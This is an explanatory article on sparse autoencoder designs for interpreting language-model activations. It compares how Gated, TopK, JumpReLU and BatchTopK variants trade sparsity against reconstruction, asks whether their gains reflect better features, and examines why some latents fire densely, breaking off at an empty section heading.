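# Sparse autoencoder architectures: reconstruction scores against feature quality

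## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and how is it scored?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal states to make them readable. It rewrites each state as a sum of a few components from a large set. Researchers hope that each component matches one concept, such as Arabic script or legal terminology. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied SAEs to language models, and SAEs then became a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. From 2024 on, researchers proposed new designs and ranked them mainly by how accurately they rebuild the internal state from a given number of components. It is not clear that a better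 rank on this measure brings better components.

### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. SAE researchers usually take this vector from the residual stream, the running state to which each layer adds its result, or from the output of a single sublayer. In Pythia-70M, a small open model that Cunningham and colleagues studied, the residual-stream vector has 512 numbers, which must hold everything a layer passes on about a token.

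Most entries do not track a single concept. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues examined, one neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation for such "polysemantic" neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features (concepts that the model itself represents) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activation vectors. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The drawback is interference, since an active feature also shifts the readings along every direction that overlaps with its own.

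*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Suppose each feature is 1 (on) with probability p and 0 (off) otherwise, independently of the other, and the network stores only the first feature minus the second. A positive value means the first feature is on, a negative value means the second is on, and zero means neither is. This reading fails only when both features are on and cancel out, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.05, that is one input in 400, whereas a network that stored the first feature perfectly and ignored the second would be wrong on one input in 20. The reading requires a nonlinear step, a cut-off at zero. The best linear prediction of either feature from the stored number accounts for only half of that feature's variance, however rare the features are.

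Trained networks learn similar arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to fit five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.

It is still unclear how far this picture applies to large language models, and there is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last but conceded that it is slightly circular. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, add that the value of SAEs does not depend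 on superposition, because a faithful, sparse and interpretable breakdown of activations would be useful even if it missed part of the model's computation.

### Encoding and decoding

If each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, then finding that set is a known mathematical problem, sparse dictionary learning. An SAE is a cheap approximate method for it. In the original design the encoder takes an activation vector x and computes

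z = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

and the decoder then computes

x̂ = Dz + c.

The list z has one number for each latent, the SAE's own unit. The number of latents is called the dictionary width, and it is usually much larger than the number of entries in x. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on vectors of 512 numbers. Each row of W is a template for one latent. The encoder subtracts a fixed vector c from x, measures how strongly the remainder matches each template, and adds that latent's offset from b. The ReLU function then replaces any negative result with zero. A latent fires on a token if its result is positive, with that number as its strength, and is off if the result is zero. Each column of D is one latent's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength, adds up the products and adds c back to get the rebuilt vector x̂, so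 only latents that fired contribute their directions.

Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise, on average over a very large number of activation vectors (8 billion in the work of Bricken and colleagues), the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' strengths multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher sets. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active. The sum stands in for the number of active latents, which changes in jumps and so gives gradient-based training no slope to follow.

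Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction halves the substitute penalty without changing the output or making the latents any sparser. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing each column of D at length one. The penalty also biases the strengths of active latents downwards, a defect that the newer designs (Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK) address in different ways.

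Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a sparse autoencoder over more powerful dictionary learning algorithms. They needed a method that scaled, and they worried that an iterative solver might recover features that the language model itself cannot access, whereas one linear map followed by a ReLU resembles the model's own layers. The worry is reasonable, but Shi and colleagues note that later proponents of the argument left it empirically untested.

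Latents and features need separate names, although much of the literature calls both "features". A latent is part of the SAE, and researchers want to find out whether it captures a feature of the language model. Researchers choose the dictionary width, which is the number of latents, so it is not a count of anything in the model. Shi and colleagues report that Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, its open collection of SAEs, with a warning that many latents probably overlap and that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

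### L0, fidelity and the frontier plot

Sparsity has a simple measure, L0, the average number of latents that fire per token. Fidelity has several. The most direct is reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between x and x̂. Because its size depends on the scale of the activations, researchers often convert it into a share, the variance explained, for which *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the formula

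variance explained = 1 − Σ Var(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ) / Σ Var(xⱼ),

where the sums run over the entries j of the vector. An SAE that returned the same average vector for every token would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Variance explained treats every direction in proportion to how much the activations vary along it, which need not match how much the direction matters to the model's output. Loss recovered is a check on the output. Researchers run the language model with x̂ in place of x and record its cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly it predicts the next token. If CE(x) is the cross-entropy with the original activations, CE(x̂) with the rebuilt ones and CE(0) with the activations set to zero, then

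loss recovered = 1 − (CE(x̂) − CE(x)) / (CE(0) − CE(x)).

An SAE that always returned zeros would score 0%, and a perfect one would score 100%. Bricken and colleagues' main SAE, with 4,096 latents, scored 79%, and one with 131,072 latents scored 94.5%.

Such percentages can make a reconstruction seem better than it is, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports a loss recovered of 98.2% for an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. But when GPT-4 ran on the reconstructed activations, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Some researchers compute the baseline by replacing the activations with their mean instead of zero, so their percentages are not comparable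 with those above.

Sparsity trades off against fidelity, so researchers compare designs using curves rather than a single pair of scores. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained several SAEs of each design on the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 9B. They fixed the width at about 131,000 latents and varied only the setting that controls sparsity. They measured each SAE on 2,048 text sequences and plotted it as a point, with L0 on the horizontal axis and fidelity on the vertical. A line through the points of one design is its sparsity–reconstruction frontier. Their main measure of fidelity was delta LM loss, the rise in cross-entropy, which doesn't use the zero baseline.

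On this plot, the better design has higher fidelity at the same L0 and needs fewer active latents to reach the same fidelity. A design whose curve is better along its whole length is a Pareto improvement. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on which L0 matters to the reader. Width has to stay fixed because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a wider SAE has an easier task, so its lower error doesn't show that its latents are better. The far right of the plot is uninformative because reconstruction becomes trivial once L0 approaches the number of dimensions.

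### Why researchers settled on the frontier

Nobody has a list of a model's true features, so an SAE can't be graded by comparing its latents with them. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure to guide their work but found none satisfactory. They tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but runs with hundreds of active latents per token could score better than sparser ones. They ended up reading latents by hand, checking how often latents fired, measuring reconstruction loss, and using toy models with known features.

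Reconstruction is by far the easiest of these to apply at scale. L0 and reconstruction error require no labelled concepts or human judges, and both follow from quantities that training already computes. They are also justified in principle, because if activations are sparse sums of feature directions, a dictionary of those directions should rebuild them from few components. Cunningham and colleagues cite both theory and experiments in which L1-penalised reconstruction recovered the directions that had generated the data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes how progress then came from small comparisons, such as testing a changed penalty or a new activation function, with later work building on whichever variant performed best. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still plots variance explained and delta LM loss against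 L0.

Many other dictionaries might also score well. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE that allows only one active latent per token. Its latents fill the space so densely that every activation vector has one that reproduces it exactly. L0 is 1, the error is zero, and no design could do better on the plot. But Gao and colleagues call the result "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Each latent stands for an entire activation vector, so two sentences that share a concept need not share a latent, and the SAE has not broken the activations into parts.

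No one can build such an SAE, and comparisons at a fixed width rule it out, but a milder gap appears at ordinary widths. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs of matching width on them. Three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The directions were independent of one another, unlike concepts in real language, so the percentages may not transfer to language models. They still show that variance explained doesn't measure the share of features found.

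### What "feature quality" can mean

People who use SAEs want several things from a latent, and each needs its own kind of test. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collects eight measures in one benchmark.

The first goal is for each latent to represent one concept. In the automated interpretability test, a language model describes a latent using texts that activate it, and the score measures how well that description predicts the latent's activation on other texts. Cunningham and colleagues used the correlation between predicted and actual activation as the score. They obtained 0.55 for a latent described as the letter "W" and words beginning with it, and −0.11 for one described as "actions performed by a subject or object". Sparse probing starts with a labelled property, such as sentiment, and tests whether it can be predicted from one or a few latents.

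A latent should also fire on every case of its concept, which is separate from firing on nothing else. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, so the latent was fairly specific. But it didn't fire on five examples of the common prefix "al-", and another latent fired in exactly those places. Absorption tests check for such gaps using concepts whose cases are easy to list, such as words that begin with a given letter.

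Separability is whether intervening on the latents can change one concept without changing others. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) switch off a few latents and use simple classifiers to check whether one concept disappears while others remain. RAVEL transfers latent values from one city to another. A clean edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

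The most practical standard is whether an SAE is useful in a task. An unlearning test, for instance, suppresses latents associated with hazardous biology and measures whether the model loses that knowledge but keeps the rest. Karvonen and colleagues consider the frontier necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE. They do not combine their measures into one score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

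## How do Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders get better scores?

The L1 penalty in the original ReLU SAE shrinks the values of latents that have correctly fired, so the SAE reconstructs activations less accurately than its latents would allow. Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs all remove this bias and also change the rule that decides which latents fire. Either change can improve the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction even if the latents represent the same things. But each design also learns its latents from scratch, so part of its gain may come from learning different ones.

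### Shrinkage

Suppose an activation contains a single feature of strength g, and one latent has exactly the right direction of length one. If the latent fires with strength a, the training loss is

(g − a)² + λa.

Reconstruction is perfect at a = g. But lowering a slightly from there adds almost no error, because the error grows with the square of the gap, while the penalty falls in direct proportion. The loss is lowest where its slope, −2(g − a) + λ, equals zero, which gives

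a = g − λ/2.

With g = 1 and λ = 1, the latent fires at half its correct strength. This adds a squared error of λ²/4 without making the SAE any sparser, since one latent is active either way. The SAE's point on the frontier plot therefore moves down but not left.

Wright and Sharkey (2024) worked through this case in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* and measured the effect, which later papers call shrinkage. Every feature loses the same amount of strength, so weak features lose the largest share, and a feature weaker than λ/2 never fires its latent. They trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on each of the six layers of Pythia-70M. In five layers, the rebuilt vectors were on average 84–89% as long as the originals. Multiplying each latent's output by a learned factor, with everything else unchanged, reduced reconstruction error by 6% and the damage to the language model's predictions, measured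 by perplexity, by 16%. In a variant that also let the decoder directions change, the reductions were 9% and 24%. The latents that fired most often in that variant needed larger corrections than the simple calculation predicts, in which a feature's frequency does not matter.

Length is an imperfect measure of shrinkage because an unbiased but inexact reconstruction is also shorter than the original on average. In the Gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead calculate the single multiplier that makes the reconstructions best fit the originals. They report its inverse, γ, which is 1 for an unbiased SAE and below 1 when there is shrinkage.

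The ReLU causes a separate problem, which would remain even without the penalty. A latent's reading is the value the encoder computes for it before any cut-off. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a feature whose absence gives readings scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, because of interference from other features. When the feature is present, the readings scatter around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A ReLU with its cut-off at 0 leaves positive readings unchanged, but the latent then fires on half of the inputs that lack the feature. Raising the cut-off to 1 reduces this to about 16% of those inputs. But a ReLU outputs only the distance above its cut-off, so readings of 1.5 and 2.5 become 0.5 and 1.5, and no rescaling can restore their original ratio. An activation function with a jump at 1 avoids this by outputting nothing for readings below 1 and the whole reading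 above it.

In signal processing, soft and hard thresholding both set values below a cut-off to zero. Soft thresholding also subtracts the cut-off from the remaining values, while hard thresholding leaves them unchanged. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that ReLU corresponds to an L1 penalty and soft thresholding, while JumpReLU and TopK correspond to L0 penalties and hard thresholding. It attributes the better scores of JumpReLU and TopK to this difference.

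### Gated: separate the decision to fire from the strength

A Gated SAE computes two readings for each latent:

g = W₁(x − c) + b₁

m = W₂(x − c) + b₂.

The latent fires if g is above zero, and its strength is then ReLU(m). The penalty applies only to g, so it can make latents fire less often without weakening those that do fire.

The decision to fire is a step, which gives training no slope to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore penalise the positive part of g and add a third term to the loss:

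‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(g)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂′‖².

Here x̂′ is the vector that the decoder would produce if the strengths were ReLU(g). The third term keeps g positive for latents that help with reconstruction, since the penalty alone would tend to switch them all off. The values in g shrink, but they only determine whether a latent fires. The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that these shrunken values don't influence the decoder itself. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let this term update the decoder, reconstruction got worse.

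Each row of W₂ is the matching row of W₁ multiplied by a learned positive number, so the design adds only two parameters per latent. Because the two readings share weights in this way, a Gated SAE computes the same function as an SAE with one reading and a jump in its activation function.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated and ReLU SAEs on the one-layer model GELU-1L, on Pythia-2.8B and on Gemma-7B. Gated training takes up to 50% more computation per step, so they gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents (196,608 against 131,072 on Gemma-7B). Gated SAEs had the better frontier at every site tested in Pythia-2.8B, and at all but one of the residual-stream and MLP-output sites in Gemma-7B (an MLP is a layer's feed-forward part). At many sites, they needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for the same loss recovered.

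The results for individual SAEs on Gemma-7B's residual stream show where the comparison is fair. Some latents stop firing during training and become "dead", so the share of live latents also matters.

| Layer | ReLU: L0 | ReLU: loss recovered | ReLU: live latents | Gated: L0 | Gated: loss recovered | Gated: live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.4 | 97.90% | 39% | 4.3 | 97.83% | 98% |
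| 20 | 27.8 | 97.15% | 88% | 12.3 | 97.14% | 97% |
| 27 | 63.4 | 61.84% | 3% | 17.3 | 81.66% | 29% |

At layer 20, most latents in both SAEs were live, and the Gated SAE matched the ReLU SAE's loss recovered with fewer than half as many active latents. Its γ was 0.997, compared with 0.879 for the ReLU SAE. The gaps at layers 6 and 27 are larger, but most of the ReLU latents there had died, so these gaps partly reflect training runs that went wrong.

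Raters judged the interpretability of 342 latents without knowing which design each came from. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether a latent had an explanation, paying particular attention to the texts that activated it most. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A test of whether they were more interpretable fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues report in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the paper, that all the raters were its authors or their colleagues. The study is too small to establish that Gated latents are easier to interpret, though it gives no sign that they are harder.

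### TopK: fix the number of active latents

Gao and colleagues removed the penalty altogether. Their encoder computes

z = TopK(W(x − c)),

which keeps the k largest readings at full strength and sets the rest to zero. The main training loss is just the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². Nothing pulls the strengths down, and L0 is k by construction, so the researcher can choose it directly instead of searching for a λ that happens to produce it.

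The drawback is that a latent outside the top k has no effect on the output, so training gives it no signal and it may never return. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. They found two remedies. One is to start training with each latent's encoder template parallel to its decoder direction. The other is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which gives dead latents the job of reconstructing whatever the live ones missed. If e = x − x̂ is the current error, and ê is a reconstruction of e from the dead latents with the highest readings (typically 512 of them), the full loss is

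‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²,

with α typically 1/32. A latent counts as dead once it has not fired for 10 million tokens. The extra term adds about 10% to the computation. With both remedies, only 7% of latents were dead in the SAE with 16 million latents that they trained on GPT-4.

"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" compares designs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, at layer 8 of 12. With 32,768 latents, TopK had lower reconstruction error than ReLU at the same L0 and was about level with Gated. With 131,072 latents, TopK damaged the model's predictions less than every alternative tested, including Gated. With L0 fixed at 128, TopK's advantage over ReLU grew as the number of latents increased.

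Gao and colleagues also examined the latents themselves, using an automatic method, Neuron to Graph, to describe each one by short patterns of tokens. At similar L0, the patterns accounted for a share of firings more than 1.5 times as large for TopK latents as for ReLU latents. The share of pattern matches on which the latent fired was at most a tenth lower for TopK. The researchers interpret this as TopK removing weak, spurious firings that no simple pattern explains. Removing those firings would make latents easier to describe even if their directions stayed the same.

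Their other test was sparse probing with single latents on 61 labelled tasks, where TopK SAEs generally did better than ReLU SAEs. Removing weak firings could not have helped, because the predictions used each latent's value before the cut-off. This suggests that the TopK encoder templates were different, and better for these tasks. Gao and colleagues describe the measure as noisy and dependent on strong assumptions about which features are natural. They also say that many activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet correspond to a single clear concept.

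### JumpReLU: learn a threshold for each latent

TopK requires the same number of latents for every token, which Gao and colleagues themselves thought was probably not ideal. A JumpReLU SAE instead learns a positive threshold θ for each latent. If r is the latent's reading, then

z = r if r > θ, and z = 0 otherwise.

The loss counts active latents directly:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀,

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of latents that fire. The penalty for a firing is λ whatever its strength, so there is no reason for shrinkage.

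The difficulty lies in training the thresholds. On a single input, a tiny change in θ almost never changes which latents fire, so the loss is flat. The average loss over many inputs is not flat, because a slightly higher threshold switches the latent off on the few inputs whose readings lie just above it. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the slope of this average loss with respect to θ. In simplified notation it is

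(B − λ) · p(θ).

Here p(θ) is the density of readings at the threshold, and B is the average squared error that the latent removes by firing on these borderline inputs. Training lowers the threshold when B is greater than λ and raises it when B is smaller, so the threshold settles where B equals λ. In the single-feature case above, a firing of strength a removes a² of error, so the threshold settles at √λ and every stronger firing passes at full strength.

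Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this slope during training with straight-through estimators, which leave the SAE's output unchanged but substitute an artificial slope when calculating the updates. The artificial slope is nonzero only if a reading falls within a narrow window around θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that its average over a batch is a standard statistical estimate (a kernel density estimate) of the true slope. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few readings fall inside it, and biased if the window is too wide. The L0 penalty affects only the thresholds, so reconstruction error alone trains the encoder templates and decoder directions, as in TopK.

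Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on residual-stream, MLP and attention activations after layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. At the same L0, JumpReLU consistently did less damage to the model's predictions than Gated, and it matched or slightly beat TopK. They call JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over existing methods. It also takes less compute to train, because it needs neither Gated's third loss term nor TopK's partial sorting.

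The same paper has the largest of the original interpretability comparisons. Five people rated 405 latents, five from each of 81 SAEs, which covered all three designs at L0 values near 20, 75 and 150. Without knowing a latent's design, they judged whether it mostly represented one concept, and their ratings were similar for all three designs. With 135 latents per design, a difference of about ten percentage points between two designs could be due to chance.

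An automated interpretability test using Google's Gemini Flash model covered far more latents, with 1,000 from each of 154 SAEs. The average correlation between predicted and true activation strengths was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated, but this difference was much smaller than the variation among latents of the same design. An untrained SAE scored much lower, so the test can at least detect a large difference. But Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the descriptions, which is easier than predicting on new texts. Both tests also start from texts on which a latent fires, so they would rarely reveal texts where the concept appears but the latent doesn't fire.

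JumpReLU has remained popular, though not always in its original form. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version used at Anthropic that replaces the L0 penalty with

λ Σ tanh(4zᵢ‖dᵢ‖),

where dᵢ is latent i's decoder direction. Each term levels off near 1 for strong firings, so the sum approximates a count of active latents. They also let the artificial slope at the jump update all of the SAE's parameters, and they add a small penalty on latents that don't fire, which reduces the number of dead ones. In this version the pressure towards sparsity reaches the encoder and decoder as well as the thresholds. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* chose JumpReLU as the main design for its SAEs on the Qwen3 models, citing its slightly better frontier and its performance in Gemma Scope.

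L0 is harder to control in JumpReLU than in TopK, because researchers have to train the SAE to find out which L0 a given λ produces. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed penalising the squared relative distance from a target L0, and this worked on Gemma 2 9B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports trouble with a similar penalty in cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that model the computation of many layers at once. The penalty weakens as L0 nears the target, so L0 stalled above it. Also, 41.2% of the JumpReLU latents were dead, against 3.0–3.2% for three TopK variants.

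### BatchTopK: share one budget across a batch

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) keeps TopK's direct control of L0 but lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. A BatchTopK SAE pools the readings for all n tokens in a training batch and keeps the n × k largest, rather than the k largest for each token. In the paper's experiments a batch held 4,096 tokens, so at k = 32 the SAE kept the 131,072 largest readings in each batch. Training is otherwise the same as for TopK, including the auxiliary loss for dead latents.

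This rule makes one token's latents depend on the other tokens in the batch, which is unacceptable once the SAE is in use. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest activation kept in each of several batches and use the average as a fixed threshold. After training, a latent fires whenever its activation exceeds this threshold, so the finished SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents instead of one for each.

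Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on the residual streams of GPT-2 small (layer 8, with 3,072 to 24,576 latents) and Gemma 2 2B (layer 12, with 16,384). BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK at k = 16, 32 and 64 on both models. On GPT-2 small, it also beat JumpReLU on both reconstruction error and damage to the model's predictions. On Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed better than JumpReLU at every k but did less damage to predictions only at k = 16. The comparison with JumpReLU is less exact than the one with TopK, because they could match JumpReLU's L0 only approximately by adjusting the penalty.

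The trained SAE activated anywhere from one latent to more than 80, depending on the input. It activated the fewest on the marker that begins each text, which carries little information. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability, but they expected it to be comparable to TopK's because the designs are so similar.

Switching to a fixed threshold can increase reconstruction error. *Cross-Layer TopK* tested a version of BatchTopK that shares its budget across layers as well as tokens. Its unexplained variance rose from 26.98% with batch selection to 29.04% with thresholding. But L0 also fell, from 360 to 289, which would increase the error somewhat on its own.

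BatchTopK and JumpReLU end up with nearly the same firing rule, so they should perform similarly. On artificial data with known features, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that their latents detected the features almost equally well and that their reconstruction scores were very close.

### How much of the gain requires different features?

Several experiments suggest that undoing shrinkage, which changes only the strengths of latents that already fire, accounts for a small part of the gain. Wright and Sharkey's rescaling removed 6% of the error. On GELU-1L, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a trained ReLU SAE's directions and the conditions under which its latents fire, then learned new scales and offsets for the strengths. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to Gated SAEs. Gao and colleagues kept the set of active latents fixed and solved for the strengths that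 minimised the error. The strengths rose on average in ReLU SAEs, as expected if they had been shrunk, but not in TopK SAEs. Much of the gap between the two designs remained.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that Gated SAEs must learn better encoder and decoder directions. But their experiment also froze the decisions about when features fire, so better decisions with the same directions could explain some of the remaining gap. They acknowledge that removing the many weak firings of ReLU SAEs might close part of the gap. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a small penalty and then removing weak firings with TopK or a threshold sometimes worked better than training it with a larger penalty to a similar L0.

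Another experiment in the Gated paper compares the decoders alone. Rajamanoharan and colleagues discarded the encoders and used a search algorithm to choose latents and their strengths for each activation. Gated decoders had a small advantage at most levels of sparsity. But the best ReLU decoder (from an SAE with an L0 of about 99) was nearly as good as the best Gated decoder (from one with an L0 of about 20). On this evidence, Gated's advantage comes mostly from how its encoder selects latents and only slightly from better decoder directions.

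Better allocation across tokens should not require new features either, since it only moves firings from simple tokens to complex ones. If BatchTopK's gain came only from this reallocation, replacing TopK with a fixed threshold in a trained SAE should bring much of the same gain. When Gao and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small, the threshold did no better than TopK when L0 was below the value used in training, and it did worse above that value. So BatchTopK's gain probably depends on training with the shared budget, which may also change what the latents learn. Bussmann and colleagues did not separate the effect of reallocation from that of any change in the latents.

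Any remaining gain must come from different directions, which are not guaranteed to match the language model's features more closely. TopK, BatchTopK and the original JumpReLU train their directions only to reduce reconstruction error, within the limits set by the firing rule.

JumpReLU and Gated SAEs can compute exactly the same functions, so JumpReLU's better frontier must come from what it learns in training. One known difference is that JumpReLU SAEs have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues think removing this difference could plausibly move JumpReLU's frontier back towards Gated's.

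## Why do some latents fire on a large share of all tokens, and is that a fault?

An SAE is meant to describe each token with a few latents specific to it, but some latents fire on a tenth, a third or even half of all tokens. Researchers call these latents dense, or high-frequency, and usually set the threshold at 10% of tokens. A latent for Arabic script is informative because few tokens are in Arabic script. A latent that fires on a third of tokens in all kinds of text is much harder to interpret, and many researchers have suspected that such latents are a by-product of training.

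For the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted dense latents by running about 10 million tokens through SAEs trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, except among the sparsest SAEs, which had almost none. With a 1% cut-off, Gated SAEs had about as many as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when L0 was high.

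Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly had already compared TopK with Gated SAEs in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates June 2024* (2024). They found that TopK SAEs had more high-frequency latents, and that these latents tended to be less interpretable when the SAE was not very sparse. Anthropic asked readers to treat these results as preliminary, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw the same tendency in JumpReLU SAEs.

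Dense latents are a tiny part of the dictionary but a much larger share of the firings. They made up less than 0.06% of the latents in every SAE that Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted, which is at most 78 out of 131,072. If 75 latents each fired on 20% of tokens, an average token would have 15 of them active, out of fewer than 100 active latents in total (all of these SAEs had an L0 below 100). Someone who reads the latents active on a single token will therefore often see dense ones, even though latents picked at random from the dictionary are almost never dense.

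### Why an L0 penalty tolerates dense latents

In a March 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced dense latents to the way these designs control sparsity. Let fᵢ be the share of tokens on which latent i fires. The average number of active latents per token is the sum of these shares, so the average penalty in a JumpReLU SAE is

λ · L0 = λ Σ fᵢ.

The penalty depends only on the sum of the latents' firing frequencies. Consider an SAE with 10,000 latents and an L0 of 50. If every latent fires on 0.5% of tokens, the sum is 10,000 × 0.005 = 50. Now suppose 20 latents fire on half of all tokens, which contributes 10, and the other 9,980 fire on about 0.4%, which contributes 40. The sum is again 50, so the penalty is the same. Smith and colleagues note that a very similar argument applies to TopK, where k fixes the total number of firings but not how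 they are distributed across latents.

The sparsity penalty allows dense latents, but they form only if they also reduce reconstruction error. A JumpReLU latent that represents a single feature fires whenever the feature's strength exceeds √λ, where λ is the penalty per firing. Suppose that activations vary along some direction on nearly every token, following a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2√λ. A latent pointing along that direction will fire on 31% of tokens, and a latent pointing the opposite way will fire on another 31%. Each firing reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, so training does not favor latents that fire less often.

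An L1 penalty may discourage such latents because it grows with firing strength. A latent's average penalty is λ times its frequency times its mean strength when it fires. If all latents fired equally strongly, this would be proportional to frequency, and the total L1 penalty, like L0, would not depend on how firing is spread across latents. The two penalties differ for latents that fire strongly. For a single feature of strength g, with both penalties set so that a latent starts to fire at the same strength t, firing lowers the total loss by g² − t² under L0 but only by (g − t)² under L1. At g = 3t these reductions are 8t² and 4t², so firing lowers the loss half as much under L1. A latent that reconstructs a direction of large variation would get this smaller reduction on a large share of all tokens.

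This fits the finding that Gated SAEs, which use an L1 penalty, have fewer very dense latents. But a strong, rare latent incurs the same loss each time it fires, and the Gated and JumpReLU designs differ in more than their penalties. The comparison in the JumpReLU paper therefore does not isolate the cause.

### A penalty that rises with frequency

If the trouble is that L0 ignores the spread of frequencies, the obvious remedy is a penalty that takes it into account. TopK has no penalty to modify, but JumpReLU training can use many different ones. Smith and colleagues added a term that is quadratic in frequency, which can be written as

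λ Σ (fᵢ + fᵢ² / f₀).

The first part is the ordinary L0 penalty. The second part is much smaller than the first for a latent that fires much less often than the chosen scale f₀, and much larger for one that fires much more often. With f₀ at 10%, the SAE whose 10,000 latents all fire on 0.5% of tokens has a penalty of 52.5λ. The SAE with 20 latents at 50% has a penalty of about 101.6λ, nearly twice as much, although its L0 is the same. During training, the penalty uses each latent's frequency in the current batch as an estimate of fᵢ.

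Smith and colleagues also considered penalising only the squared frequencies. For a given L0, the sum of squares is smallest when all latents fire equally often, so this version pushes every latent towards the average. It penalises rare firings very little, and the resulting SAEs would lack rare latents as well as dense ones. Keeping the linear part of the penalty avoids this.

In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the combined penalty largely eliminated dense latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the ordinary penalty, as expected, since training no longer optimises L0 directly, but it still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs.

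Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought JumpReLU might owe its lead over Gated SAEs to its dense latents. The last result suggests that dense latents account for some of JumpReLU's reconstruction score but not for most of its lead, though that result comes from only one layer of one model.

### Averaging over latents or over firings

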